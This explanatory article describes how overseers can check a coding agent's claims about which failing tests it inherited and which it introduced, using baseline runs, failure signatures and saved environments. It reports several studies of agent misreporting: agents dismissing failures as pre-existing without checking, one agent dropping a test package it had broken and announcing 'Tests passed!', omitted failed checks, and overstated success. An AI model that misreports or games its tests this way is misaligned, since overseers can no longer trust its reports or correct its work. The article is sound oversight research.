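# Checking a coding agent's claims about which defects it introduced and which it inherited

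## What does it mean to say that a defect was introduced or inherited?

A coding agent is an AI system that edits the files of a software project, runs commands in it and reports on its work. Some of the project's automated tests may still fail when the agent finishes a task, and the agent often says in its report where the failures came from. Such a statement is an attribution claim, which assigns a failure to a particular change or to a particular author's code. *ANTE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, one step before the end of its task, wrote "Without my change, 13 tests fail", described all the failures as network errors, and concluded that its change had added none.

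An overseer, who may be a person or another program, has to decide whether to accept or revert the agent's work, who should make the remaining repairs, and how to score the agent. An overseer who believes a false claim that a defect was inherited will accept a broken change and misdirect the repair.

Agents also make many false statements that do little harm. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined 188 agent sessions that ended in failing code and found 4,741 faulty claims, about 25 per session. Only 182 of these claims led directly to a defect, but 127 of the 188 failing results were traced to at least one of them. The study counted claims of every kind, so it gives no separate error rate for attribution claims. It suggests that an overseer should pick out the claims on which a decision depends. "These failures are not mine" is usually one of them, because the agent stops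 working on a failure once it has made the claim.

### Snapshots, diffs and tests

Most software projects keep their history in a version-control system, usually Git. Each Git commit saves a snapshot of all the project's files and records its place in the project's history. Git can compare two snapshots to produce a diff, which is a list of the edits between them. Many users think of a commit as a diff, and GitHub's *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020) traces much of the confusion about Git to this. The distinction matters for attribution because an overseer can restore and run an old snapshot but can't run a diff.

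Git also identifies everything it stores by a checksum, a string of 40 characters calculated from the contents. An overseer can therefore name a snapshot exactly and detect any later alteration. Changes in the working tree, the copy of the files on disk that a developer or agent edits, lack this protection until they are committed, and an agent may finish without committing anything. A careful overseer therefore saves the working tree itself at the start and end of the session.

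A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Google's *Testing Overview* describes how a test that one engineer writes goes into a pool, the test suite, that benefits the whole team. An agent that runs the suite mostly runs tests that other people wrote for other purposes, so it can easily encounter failures unrelated to its task.

How to interpret a test result after a change depends on the result before it. According to Google's *Testing for Reliability*, each test that passes both before and after a change reduces the uncertainty about what the change did. A test that passed before and fails after suggests a regression, meaning that something that used to work no longer does. If the test failed both times, the second failure alone is little evidence about the change. A newly written test has no earlier result to compare with.

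At the end of a session the overseer has the agent's closing message, which contains the attribution claim, and the changed files and a log of the agent's commands and their output, which contain the evidence for or against it. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents extend one software feature in several stages, used such logs to record why each agent stopped. Some agents stopped after a successful check, some without any check, and others after seeing a failure that they ignored or dismissed. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or pre-existing.

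### Four failures in an invoice program

Suppose the owner of an invoice program asks a coding agent to add CSV export. The agent writes the export and a test for it. Then it runs the whole test suite, sees four failures, and reports that they are "all pre-existing".

The tax test failed before the session began because an old function rounds the tax on each line of an invoice when it should round only the total. The date-format test passed before the session and fails now because the agent changed a shared date function to suit the CSV file, which also changed the dates on printed invoices.

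The new export test fails because the export uses an old pagination helper, a function that splits long lists into pages, and the helper drops the last row. According to its description, the helper should include every row. Until now only the invoice screen used it, and that screen happens to put an empty row at the end of each list, so the dropped row was always empty.

The upload test fails on some runs, with or without the agent's change, because old code sometimes looks for an uploaded file before it arrives. Programmers call a test flaky if it can both pass and fail on the same code.

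### What remains when the agent's change is gone

"Pre-existing" can describe a defect or a failure. A defect is a mistake in the code, while a failure is a wrong result that someone can observe. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes a step between them called an infection, a wrong value or state inside the running program. Every failure comes from an infection caused by a defect. But a defect need not cause an infection, and later steps may mask or correct an infection before anyone sees it. Code can therefore pass every test in its suite and still contain any number of defects.

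Specialists in dependable systems make a similar distinction with the words fault, error and failure, which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In lecture slides from HPI's *Dependable Systems Course* (2014), an internal fault is active when it produces an error and dormant when it does not. The pagination helper contained a dormant fault as long as the last row was empty.

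Defining introduced and inherited defects requires a baseline, the snapshot the overseer judges against. For now, the baseline is the state of the files when the session began. The overseer imagines the files without the agent's change, which is the same as the baseline if nobody else has edited them since, and then considers the faulty code and the failure separately.

An introduced defect is absent from the baseline and comes from the agent's change, so reverting the change removes the faulty code. An inherited defect was already in the baseline, so the faulty code remains after a revert. An exposed defect is an inherited defect that caused no failure until new code triggered it. Reverting the change stops the failure but leaves the faulty code in place.

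| Failing test | Faulty code once the change is gone | Failure once the change is gone | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | stays | stays | inherited |
| Date format | disappears | disappears | introduced |
| Export | stays | disappears | inherited and exposed |
| Upload | stays | still occurs on some runs | inherited |

So the agent's report is right about the tax and upload tests and wrong about the date-format test. It is half right about the export test. The helper's defect existed before the session, but the failure did not, because the program had no export then.

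A failure can also remain after the faulty code is removed. Suppose the agent had added a second rounding mistake to the tax function. Removing that mistake would not make the tax test pass, because the old one would still break it. A test that was already failing can therefore hide an introduced defect, so the earlier failure does not show that the agent made nothing worse.

Some failures involve no defect in the project. The agent in *ANTE* attributed its thirteen failures to 503 errors, which a web server returns when it is unavailable. Those failures could predate the agent's change even if the project's own files contain no faulty code.

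How the export failure is classified depends on what the code was supposed to do as well as on its history. The helper counts as defective because it does not behave as described. If the description had required callers to add an empty last row, the helper would be sound, and the agent would have introduced a defect by not adding the row. The code and the test results would be the same in both cases, so an overseer has to find out what the old code was supposed to do before labeling a defect as exposed.

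### The choice of baseline

Suppose the same agent wrote the faulty tax function in a session last week. The defect is inherited relative to the start of today's session, but the agent introduced it relative to the project as it stood before the agent first worked on it. Because both descriptions are true, calling the defect "pre-existing" is incomplete without a stated baseline.

An agent that works on a project for a long time often inherits defects from its own earlier work. Wang and colleagues gave ten agents 73 tasks of two to ten stages each. Each agent kept the same files throughout a task, and the researchers neither told it when a stage had failed nor rolled back its work. They called a defect inherited if it came from an earlier stage, even though the same agent had written that stage. Inherited defects contributed to 72.9% of the failed later stages and were the only cause in 47.1%.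 If the researchers had instead compared against the repository as it was before the first stage, they would have counted all of these defects as introduced by the agent.

In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It could therefore call the resulting failure pre-existing in good faith. Running the failing test on the code from the start of the current stage could even confirm the claim, because that code would already contain the agent's own defect.

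The baseline should therefore depend on the decision being made. An overseer who is deciding whether to accept today's change needs the files as they were this morning. An overseer who is scoring the agent on a month of work needs the files as they were before the month began, because a later baseline would count some of the agent's own mistakes as inherited. Even for a single session, the last commit can be the wrong baseline. If the owner of the invoice program had half-finished, uncommitted edits on disk when the agent started, a comparison with the last commit would attribute those edits to the agent.

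Linux kernel developers write the baseline into the bug report. Under the kernel documentation's *Handling regressions*, a report includes a line such as "introduced: v5.13..v5.14-rc1", which gives a tracking program the range of versions in which the problem began. If someone has traced the problem to a single commit, the line names that commit instead. Developers can also mark a report as invalid on the ground that the problem has always existed.

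### Origin, trigger and repair

"Whose bug is it?" can be a question about when the faulty code appeared, what made it fail, or who should repair it. For the date-format test, the three answers agree because the agent wrote the faulty code, its change caused the failure, and it is the natural candidate to repair the code. The answers differ when old and new code cause a failure together.

New code that contains no mistake can trigger a failure by exposing a bug in old code. The Linux kernel documentation quotes Linus Torvalds, the kernel's lead developer, on a case from September 2019. Just before a release, he reverted a commit that he said "wasn't actually buggy". The commit had improved the pattern in which the kernel reads and writes data, but the improvement exposed an old bug in an unrelated area, and a kernel upgrade failed for a user. Torvalds wrote that the problem "was really pre-existing",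 but he still removed the new commit, intending to restore it once the developers had agreed on how to handle the old bug. Theories of joint causation address how much the old bug and the new commit each contributed to the failure.

Torvalds was applying a policy about repair. Kernel developers must fix or withdraw any change that breaks something that worked for users, even if those users relied on a bug. The policy applies only when a change breaks a real user's way of working, so a failing test is not enough.

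Google takes the opposite approach to changes in shared infrastructure. If such a change causes an outage in a product, but no test in the company's common automated system revealed the problem, the infrastructure change is not considered at fault. Engineers there call this the Beyoncé Rule. It exists because, at Google's scale, an infrastructure engineer cannot track down every affected team and ask how to run its private tests. But since 2012, infrastructure teams have had to move internal users to new versions themselves or update in a way that keeps old uses working.

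Suppose the invoice program had no date-format test, and a customer complained about the dates on a printed invoice. The kernel's policy would require the agent's change to the date function to be fixed or withdrawn. Under Google's policy, if the date function counted as shared infrastructure, whoever maintained printed invoices would be at fault for not writing a test for them. The defect's origin and the failure's cause are the same under either policy. An overseer can investigate them by experiment, but has to decide on the repair policy separately, preferably before the agent starts work.

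The overseer's decisions depend on different answers. Reverting the whole session would restore the dates and remove the failing export, but it would leave the tax and upload failures, along with the faulty helper, which later code might use. The overseer can accept the export only after someone repairs the helper. To score the agent, the overseer has to judge its code and its report separately. The agent did not write the helper's defect, but it broke the date format and then reported that it had not.

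## How often do coding agents blame earlier code, and do they check first?

The agent working on the invoice program called all four failures pre-existing. It could have checked this with a baseline run, which runs a failing test on the baseline to see whether it fails there too. Wang and colleagues measured how often agents blame a failure on something other than their own change, and how often they do a baseline run first.

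### Dismissed failures in FEATUREARC

The benchmark has 73 tasks, divided into 263 stages and drawn from 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. In the paper's example task, the agent has to write a function that starts a run in the first stage, write one that also waits for the run to finish in the second, and add file uploads in the third. After every stage, the researchers run hidden tests of both the new behavior and behavior that already existed. The agent never sees the results, so it has to judge its work by the tests it finds in the repository or writes itself.

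The ten agents each attempted every stage, for a total of 2,630 attempts. Of these, 367 (14%) ended on a failing test, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated or pre-existing in 321 of them (87.5%). The agent had first run the same test on the code from the start of the stage in only 23 of those dismissals (7.2%). Tencent's Hunyuan 4 Preview, the one agent with separate figures in the paper, checked in 5 of its 44 dismissals. The other nine agents checked in 18 of 277 (6.5%), so the low rate does not come from a single agent.

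Three language models independently labeled the logs of these sessions, using the same written definitions. For every dismissal, they recorded whether a baseline run supported it, the agent had left it unverified, or the log contradicted it. The paper used the majority label, and its first author decided when all three models disagreed. A human check matters because each of the three models comes from a company that also had an agent among the ten. The first author labeled 180 stages without seeing the models' answers. The author and the models both found a dismissal in 44 cases, and they agreed on the evidence for it in 41 of them (93.2%, 95% confidence interval 81.8% to 97.7%).

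The count of 23 is small, so a few misread logs could change it noticeably. But even if 18% of the labels were wrong, and every error were an overlooked baseline run, the agents would have checked only about a quarter of their dismissals.

### What the count leaves open

A claim the agent never checked may still be true. The labels describe how the agent supported its explanation, and the models assigned them before receiving any hidden test results. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 321 explanations were false.

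Some evidence suggests that many of these claims were true. Stages that ended on a failing test passed the hidden tests for new behavior in 45.2% of cases, not far below the 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing test. If most of the dismissed failures had come from broken new code, the gap would probably be wider. The agents also worked in containers without internet access, where a test that needs an outside server fails with or without the agent's change. The web-server errors that the agent in *ANTE* reported were failures of roughly this kind. But a stage can pass every hidden test for new behavior even if the agent has broken something old. The hidden tests and the agents' own tests also often check different things, so these figures can't be used to calculate how often the claims were wrong.

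The 87.5% describes only agents that stopped with a failure unresolved, so it is not the share of all failures that agents blame on earlier code. An agent that accepts a failure as its own will usually keep working until the test passes, and the stage then no longer counts among the 367. An agent that stops while the test is still failing needs some explanation for stopping.

An agent can also remove a failure from its test results by changing which tests it runs. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a session in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a test was failing "because my implementation now skips cleanup for JWT", a type of login token. The agent then left out the package containing the test, ran the remaining tests in a short mode, and announced "Tests passed!" Its final submission did not mention the failure. Counting only the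 last test result would classify this session as a success, even though the agent had correctly blamed itself a few steps earlier.

A log can also contain a baseline run in which no tests ran. In a session from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), an agent working on pytest, a Python testing tool, backed up its edited files, restored the old versions and started a baseline run. The shell stopped with an error before any test ran. The agent put its patch back and later reran the baseline successfully, but its reports left out the failed attempt. The omission did not affect the final comparison, but an overseer who searched the log only for commands that restore old files would have counted the failed attempt as a check. The overseer also needs to look for test output.

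### Why the claim is often plausible

An agent that handles many requests in the same project often starts from code it broke itself. In FEATUREARC, agents rarely noticed the defects they had left in earlier stages. When they did notice one, they often repaired it, doing so in 34 of 50 stages.

Earlier mistakes affected new work. Agents passed the next stage's tests for new behavior in 70.2% of cases after passing a stage, and in 22.6% after failing one. When Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the figures were 72.6% and 29.0%, so differences in stage difficulty explain little of the gap. Differences in the agents' ability may explain some of it, since more capable agents are more likely to reach a stage with working code.

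Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, removed this difficulty by comparing each agent with itself. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python repositories. An agent attempted each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. They had first replayed the developers' changes in order and confirmed that the tests for earlier changes still passed, except for a few that a later change made obsolete. If one of the remaining tests fails on the agent's version, the agent's work must be at fault.

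In 1,349 of 1,996 later tasks (68%), the agent's version of the code already failed earlier tests when the task began. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task, so the requested behavior was missing. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, and in 26%, a name the tests needed was missing or had the wrong form. Of the tasks that began with these failures, 1.9% ended with all the tests passing, compared with 23.7% when agents did the same tasks on the developers' code. Agents' success rate on the new task itself was also 7.6 percentage points lower. When the agent's earlier code passed all the earlier tests, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code.

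An agent could have called any of those failures pre-existing in good faith, because it began each task in a fresh session with no memory of its earlier work. But it could not see the failing tests, and the researchers did not count claims about where failures came from. Their study measures how often the conditions for an honest but misleading claim arise.

One of their cases shows how an agent seeing such a failure for the first time could reasonably call it unrelated. An agent had to make a program that reads job schedules work under Python 3, which lacks the name "xrange", which the old code used. The developers had solved this by defining the name once for the whole file, but the agent rewrote only the lines that its task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. The project later gained new code that used the name, and in the third task 8 of 10 tests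 failed on the agent's version with an error in code that had nothing to do with the request.

### The odds over a long chain of requests

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested longer histories by running each of ten models on 280 chains of 20 requests, built from 140 Python repositories. Each request started a new conversation on the code left by the previous request. The models completed between 66% and 84% of the individual requests, but on average they finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing. They repaired between 14% and 33% of the tests that failed at some point in a chain.

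We can use these records to estimate roughly how often an agent would be right if it called every failure of an old test pre-existing without checking. Cuadron and Gupta graded 55,545 requests. In about 22% of them, the code already failed at least one hidden test when the agent received it, and still failed that test afterwards. In about 2.5%, the agent broke a test that had been passing. If agents could see these tests, always calling the failures pre-existing would be right far more often than wrong, but it would be wrong about every regression the agent caused. An overseer learns little from an agent's good record on such claims unless the record includes cases in which the agent was at fault. The old failures in these chains came from the agent's own work on earlier requests, because the developers' code passes all of the hidden tests.

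The two benchmarks seem to give conflicting results on regressions. Wang and colleagues call them uncommon, finding that only 3.3% of runs whose finished feature worked had broken behavior that existed before the task. In the longer chains, 23% to 43% of attempts broke a passing test at some request, depending on the model. In 44% of the chains that had a failure, the first failure was a regression. The results differ partly because the 3.3% excludes runs in which the new feature failed. The chains are also much longer than FEATUREARC's tasks, which average 3.6 stages, and the agent starts each request without its earlier conversation. In 85% of the regressions that were a chain's first failure, the agent broke something it had added or changed for an earlier request, typically about three requests before.

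In one case that Cuadron and Gupta traced, GPT-5.6 had added three decorators to a library for command-line programs. A decorator is a short label above a function, and these registered the function as a command. The next request, in a new conversation, was to make the three work together. The agent saw in the Git history that the latest commit had added them and concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote them, and two no longer worked on their own, although the previous request had required them to. The tests it could see passed, except for two failures in the drawing of progress bars, which it called "preexisting" and "unrelated". The agent may well have been right about those failures, but only the hidden tests covered the behavior it had just broken.

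In another case, Claude Fable 5 checked its claim but still broke working code. Its task was to write a function that turns a list into text. Two existing tests failed in a neighboring function, so the agent set its changes aside with "git stash" and ran the tests again. They still failed, and the agent rightly called the failures pre-existing. The rerun didn't show whether the code or the tests were wrong, but the agent edited the neighboring function until the tests passed. These visible tests were out of date. They still expected a colon that the agent had left out of the output at an earlier request. Putting the colon back broke two hidden tests that had been passing.

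Reading the code is not a dependable substitute for running it. Cuadron and Gupta also asked the ten models to review finished implementations, half of which were wrong. Seven of the models accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong ones, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Deciding whether code is correct is a different task from deciding who broke it, but an agent needs much the same skill to rule out its own change as the cause by rereading it.

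In earlier runs with five models, Cuadron and Gupta sampled 300 requests that agents had submitted as complete but that failed the hidden tests. In at least 43 of these, the agent's own test output had named a test that later failed the hidden check, and the agent's last mention of that test still reported a failure. Cuadron and Gupta did not classify how the agents explained those failures, so in some cases the agent may not have claimed either that it introduced the defect or that it inherited it.

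### Attribution claims among other reporting errors

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories for moments when a developer objected to what an agent reported. A language model extracted 16,118 such episodes, and two people who reviewed a sample of 200 judged 93% of them genuine. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing a success that had not happened. The overall rate of episodes fell during the period studied, but the share that involved misreporting grew. The method cannot find false reports that the developer believed, and a false claim that a defect was pre-existing is probably easy to believe, since disproving it means going back to the old code.

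Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked more closely at part of this material, selecting cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session record and could classify 339 claims. Overstated success was by far the largest category. Their taxonomy has no separate class for attribution claims, but a mistaken one could fall into several of its classes, as these examples from the invoice program show.

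| Type of claim | Number among the 339 | How it could arise in the invoice program |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | The agent calls the export finished although it drops the last row |
| Unsupported causal explanation | 25 | The agent blames the network for the upload failure without testing that cause |
| Misreported check outcome | 21 | The agent reports that the date-format test failed on the old code, but that run crashed before the test started |
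| Result credited to the wrong state of the code | 12 | The agent runs the date-format test on its edited files and presents the result as a baseline run |

The real cases are similar. In one, an assistant agent suggested that an audio component might be receiving no sound. The main agent's final report stated as fact that the component carries no audio data, though nothing in the session had isolated that component as the cause. In another, an agent wrote that its fix was "already on that PR", referring to the pull request (a proposed set of changes) that the user was discussing. The fix existed, but it was not in that pull request, which the project had merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix. Similarly, a test result supports an attribution claim only if the test ran on the right snapshot of the code.

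Yang and colleagues, who also built a detector for unfaithful claims, examined 435 work reports from a separate random sample of sessions in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding conversations. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and two or more in 100 of those. They describe the figure as a property of their sample rather than an estimate for the whole collection. It covers claims of every kind, so it doesn't give an error rate for claims about whether the agent introduced or inherited a defect, or show whether errors in those claims favor the agent.

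The annotators labeled a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, so an unfaithful claim could still be true. Skipping a test was not enough to earn the label, so the 298 dismissals in FEATUREARC made without a baseline run would not all count as unfaithful. For example, if a log showed the same network error in dozens of tests, an annotator might accept the agent's explanation without a baseline run. But if the log showed only one failed assertion in a file the agent had just edited, calling the failure "pre-existing" would claim more than the agent had established.

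## What does re-running the tests on the starting code prove?

An overseer can check a claim that a failure is pre-existing by doing the baseline run that the agent skipped. This means running the same test on the code from before and after the session, with everything else kept the same. Any difference in the results must then come from the code.

1. Restore the baseline into a new, empty directory, and put the agent's finished files in another.
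2. Give both copies the same operating system, tools, settings and test data, along with the library versions that the project's own files specify.
3. Run the same test with the same command on both copies, and save the full output.
4. Confirm that the test ran in both places, then compare the results test by test.

Agents sometimes re-run the tests in their own working directory instead, using "git stash" to set their edits aside. By default, that command leaves in place any new files that Git isn't tracking, so the agent may be testing a mix of old and new code. It can also put the agent's edits at risk. In one session in *ANTE*, an agent repairing Requests, a Python library for web requests, found the original code where its edits should have been and suspected that "git stash" had reverted them.

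Even in a separate directory, tests of the baseline copy can load the agent's edited files without any warning. This can happen when the project is installed in "editable" mode, which Python developers often use, because Python then loads the code from one fixed directory. The overseer should therefore install each copy separately.

The overseer should also re-run the tests on a clean copy of the finished files rather than rely on the output from the agent's session. If a failure appeared in the session but not in the clean copy, something outside the saved files probably caused it.

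### The four possible results

| Baseline | After the session | What the pair of results supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The change did not break what the test checks |
| Pass | Fail | The failure is new, and the agent's change brought it about |
| Fail | Fail | The failure is older than the change, but the change may have added another defect |
| Fail | Pass | The change removed the failure |

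In the invoice program, the date-format test passes on the starting code and fails on the finished files, which refutes the agent's claim that the failure was pre-existing. The tax test fails on both, which supports the agent's claim about that failure. The upload test needs repeated runs, because a single run on each version could give any combination of pass and fail by chance. The export test has no result on the starting code to compare with.

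If a test passes on the starting code but fails after the agent's change, the result implicates the change as a whole. It does not show which edit is responsible or whether the faulty line was already in the starting code.

The overseer should compare failing tests by name, because the totals can match even when different tests fail. If thirteen tests fail before the session and thirteen after it, the agent may have fixed one and broken another. The agent in *ANTE* that reported thirteen network failures had run the tests without its change. Its claim was reasonably well supported, since its final version passed all 56 hidden tests for existing behavior.

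If a failing test executes lines that the agent edited, that does not show that the edit caused the failure, so reading the diff cannot replace the baseline run. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (Anand, 2026) measured how well this inference works with pytest-testmon, a tool that records which source lines each Python test executes. A commit had made 151 of the 604 tests in the sample fail. The tool flagged 316 tests as affected by the commit, but only 131 of those failed. Most of the tests that ran changed code therefore still passed, even in a sample with an unusually high share of failures.

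The opposite inference was more reliable. The tool flagged every failing test for which it had data. If a failing test executes none of the edited lines, an overseer therefore has some reason to suspect another cause. However, an agent can also break a test by editing a settings or data file, which a record of executed source lines may not cover.

The overseer should run the whole suite on both copies, since an agent can only make claims about failures it has seen. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), a benchmark on updating tests after a code change, includes a case from jsoup, a Java library for web pages, in which a change of 12 source lines required updates to five tests in three files. The agent Codex CLI found two of the failures only when it ran the full suite, because they were in a different package. The change also altered line breaks in the output, but another test kept passing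 because it removed line breaks before checking the output. A test that passes on both copies is therefore evidence only about what it compares.

### Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests

Coding benchmarks use two rows of the table. A fail-to-pass test fails on the starting code and passes on the developers' solution, so it checks the behavior the task asks for. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so it checks that existing behavior still works. *FEATUREARC* validated both kinds by running them on the developers' code before and after each stage.

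*Autonomous Code Review* (2026) records such checks for its hidden tests. Each selected test failed on the starting snapshot and passed with the developers' original fix applied. The paper notes that this shows only that the test is sensitive to that fix. The test may still miss some of what a correct solution must do.

When an agent's solution replaces the developers' solution, a failing pass-to-pass test indicates a regression, and a failing fail-to-pass test indicates unfinished work. The unfinished work also failed its test before the session, but the agent was asked to fix that failure, so calling it pre-existing is no excuse. An overseer should separate the tests for the requested work from the rest before using baseline runs to judge the agent's claims.

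A test that fails both before and after the developers' solution belongs to neither group, so a benchmark score based on the two groups does not measure how an agent handles an inherited failure like the one in the tax test.

### Moving a test between snapshots

A test that the agent wrote during the session has no earlier result, but the overseer can often get one by copying the test into the baseline and running it there. Suppose the invoice program had no tax test, and the agent wrote one that fails. The tax function existed before the session, so the new test can run on the baseline. If it fails there with the same wrong total, the agent inherited the failure.

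*ExecCritic* (2026) automates this step. An agent writes a test for a reported bug, and a separate program applies the test to an isolated, clean copy of the faulty code and runs only the tests that the agent listed.

If an agent's new test also passes on the old code, the test is not evidence that the agent repaired anything. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines performance fixes by coding agents by running the tests included with each fix on the code from before and after it. A test that already passes on the unfixed code would not catch a later change that undid the improvement.

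Some tests cannot run on the old code because they call a function that did not exist yet. The invoice program's export test is one of these. In a compiled language such as Java or Rust, one missing function can prevent a whole group of tests from compiling, including unrelated ones. The overseer should record tests that couldn't run as having no result, because recording them as failures would make new problems look inherited. Moving the new test into its own file sometimes lets the others compile.

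Edited tests need more care because the runs before and after the session no longer perform the same check. Suppose the agent had changed the date-format test to accept the new dates. Each version of the test would pass on the matching version of the code, so the table would not show the regression. The overseer can detect it by running the original test on the finished code.

Anand used this technique to study when coding agents should discard their stored notes about a project. Anand treated each passing test as a claim about how the code behaves and looked for commits that made such claims false. Each test ran ten times on the code before a commit and ten times on the code after it. Anand kept a test only if it passed all ten earlier runs and gave the same result in all ten later ones. None of the first 1,005 tests, which the commits had not edited, went from passing to failing.

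The projects Anand studied use continuous integration, a service that runs the test suite on each proposed change. Developers normally can't merge a commit that makes an existing test fail, so if they change behavior on purpose, they update the affected test in the same commit. Anand therefore took the code from after each commit, restored the earlier version of every test file the commit had changed, and ran those tests. Of the 10,369 tests, 184 (1.8%) went from passing to failing. That rate is higher than for ordinary commits because Anand chose commits that deleted many lines of test assertions.

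An agent's unfinished session has not passed through such a gate, so an overseer may find unedited tests that the agent broke. But Anand's first attempt shows that when the author of a change can also edit the tests, a comparison that covers only unedited tests can miss every change in behavior.

A restored test that fails shows that behavior changed, and the change may have been intended. The developers in Anand's sample had changed the behavior on purpose and updated their tests to match. If the invoice program's owner had asked for a new date format on every document, the original date-format test should fail. The overseer has to compare the failure with the request before calling it a regression.

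Restoring the main test file may not be enough, because tests often depend on shared data and setup code that the agent can also edit. The evaluation in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* restores a snapshot of the agent's work, then resets the test files covered by the benchmark to their original versions so that the agent's edits to those files cannot affect the score. It then applies the benchmark's own tests and runs the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass groups.

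### Runs that produce no result

A baseline run proves nothing about the starting code if no tests started, as happened at first in the pytest session from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*. The agent had called pytest from a shell with "set -u", which makes the shell stop when a command uses a variable that hasn't been set. The shell stopped because ZSH_VERSION wasn't set, and the baseline output was empty. The agent's later run, without "set -u", succeeded.

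A script that searched the empty output for failed tests would have found none. It might then have recorded every test as passing on the baseline and attributed every later failure to the agent.

An early version of Anand's program made the opposite mistake by counting missing test results as failures. Pytest collects tests from their files before running any of them, and an error during collection can abort the whole batch, leaving its tests without results. The program therefore reported fifteen false changes from pass to fail, all from a commit that had edited an unrelated module. If the same thing happened during a baseline run, new failures would look inherited, which would favor the agent.

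A reliable comparison needs a third category, besides pass and fail, for tests without a result. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for finding bugs in whole repositories, used scripts that print how many tests failed, passed and were skipped, and that stop with an error if they cannot read those numbers from the test program's output. Similarly, *Autonomous Code Review* separates attempts that failed while installing dependencies from those in which the selected test ran and failed.

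The overseer should look for this evidence in the session log. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* tested a language model on questions about coding sessions, including their failures and progress. The model scored 92.7% with the full record of a session and 52.0% with only the agent's reports and the user's instructions. It could recover the aborted baseline, among other events, only from the full record.

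### When the same test fails for different reasons

A test that was already failing can hide a new defect. Suppose the tax test requires a total of 107.00 and gets 107.01 on the baseline, but 112.35 on the finished code because of a second mistake in the tax function. The test fails both times, so it stays in the table row that supports the agent's claim, and only the failure messages show that the total changed.

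The overseer should compare failure signatures as well as pass/fail results. A signature usually combines the type of error, its message and its stack trace, which lists the function calls in progress when the error occurred. If the tax test fails on the baseline because of a wrong total and on the finished code because a function is missing, the cause of the second failure is new, even though the test was already failing.

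In *230,439 Test Failures Later*, Alshammari, Ammann and colleagues (2024) compared failure signatures to tell flaky failures from real ones. They matched only the error type and the stack trace, after removing some lines that Java generates unpredictably. They left out the error message because it often contains details that vary from run to run. In one project, two otherwise equivalent failures to find a network host had different messages because each named a different IP address.

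Ignoring the error message would hide the change in the tax test. Both failures are wrong totals caught by the same assertion, so the error type and probably the stack trace would match, and only the message contains the total, 107.01 or 112.35. An overseer could keep the message and replace only the parts known to vary, such as addresses and timestamps. Line numbers in stack traces also need replacing when the code has changed, because adding a line near the top of a file shifts the numbers below it.

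Alshammari and colleagues tested their approach on 498 flaky tests from 22 Java projects. They produced real failures by planting small mistakes in the code, and confirmed each failure by repeating it 20 times. Matching signatures achieved 100% specificity in some projects, meaning it never classified a real failure as flaky, but it was useless in others. The study did not compare old failures with new ones, so these results are not error rates for attribution. But the results do suggest that an overseer should test a matching rule on known failures from the same project before trusting it.

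Even identical signatures leave some doubt. Most tests stop at the first failed assertion, so an old failure can prevent the test from reaching a new one. The overseer can check for this by repairing the old defect in both copies. In the tax example, the repaired baseline would pass, so if the repaired finished code still failed, the agent must have introduced another defect that the old one had hidden.

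### Changes outside version control

A Git snapshot records the project's files, but a test result also depends on things outside the project, such as the operating system and installed libraries. *RELAY* (2026) describes this problem for OSS-Fuzz, a service that looks for crashes in open-source programs by running them on large numbers of generated inputs. Building a program may involve downloading a base system, packages and a compiler, any of which can change or disappear while the program's source code stays the same.

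Paina and colleagues encountered such a change. Their setup requested Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, by a general version label instead of an exact number. A later rebuild therefore installed a newer release, whose different Unicode character tables broke 32 tests in the PDF viewer pdf.js. If an overseer had run the baseline before the rebuild and the agent's version after it, all 32 failures would have looked like regressions. Paina and colleagues now require an exact Node version and install libraries from a lockfile, which lists the precise versions a project uses.

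Baseline runs become harder as time passes. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) reports an attempt to build 18,904 Android app versions again, all of which had once been rebuilt into exact copies of the published files. The attempt succeeded for 15,831 (83.7%), and the paper attributes the failures to changes in the surrounding tools and services. An overseer who may need to audit a session months later should save an image of the whole environment at the start, including the installed software.

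The agent can also change the environment. Suppose it upgrades a date library on the machine without recording the upgrade in the project's files, and the new version breaks the date-format test. If the overseer runs the old code on the same machine, the test fails too, and the failure looks inherited. If the overseer instead runs the old code in the saved starting environment, the test passes, which shows that the failure was not inherited.

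If the agent records the upgrade in the project's lockfile, the new library is part of its change, so each copy should use the versions in its own lockfile. Forcing both copies to use the same library would remove the difference that the overseer wants to test. A third run, with the old code and the new library, can show whether the upgrade alone is enough to cause the failure.

Some conditions cannot be saved in an image. An outside server may be down during one run and up during the next, and some tests start to fail after a certain date. It helps to run both copies close together in time and to repeat the baseline run at the end. If the second baseline result differs from the first, the agent's code cannot have caused the difference.

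### Defects that no test reveals

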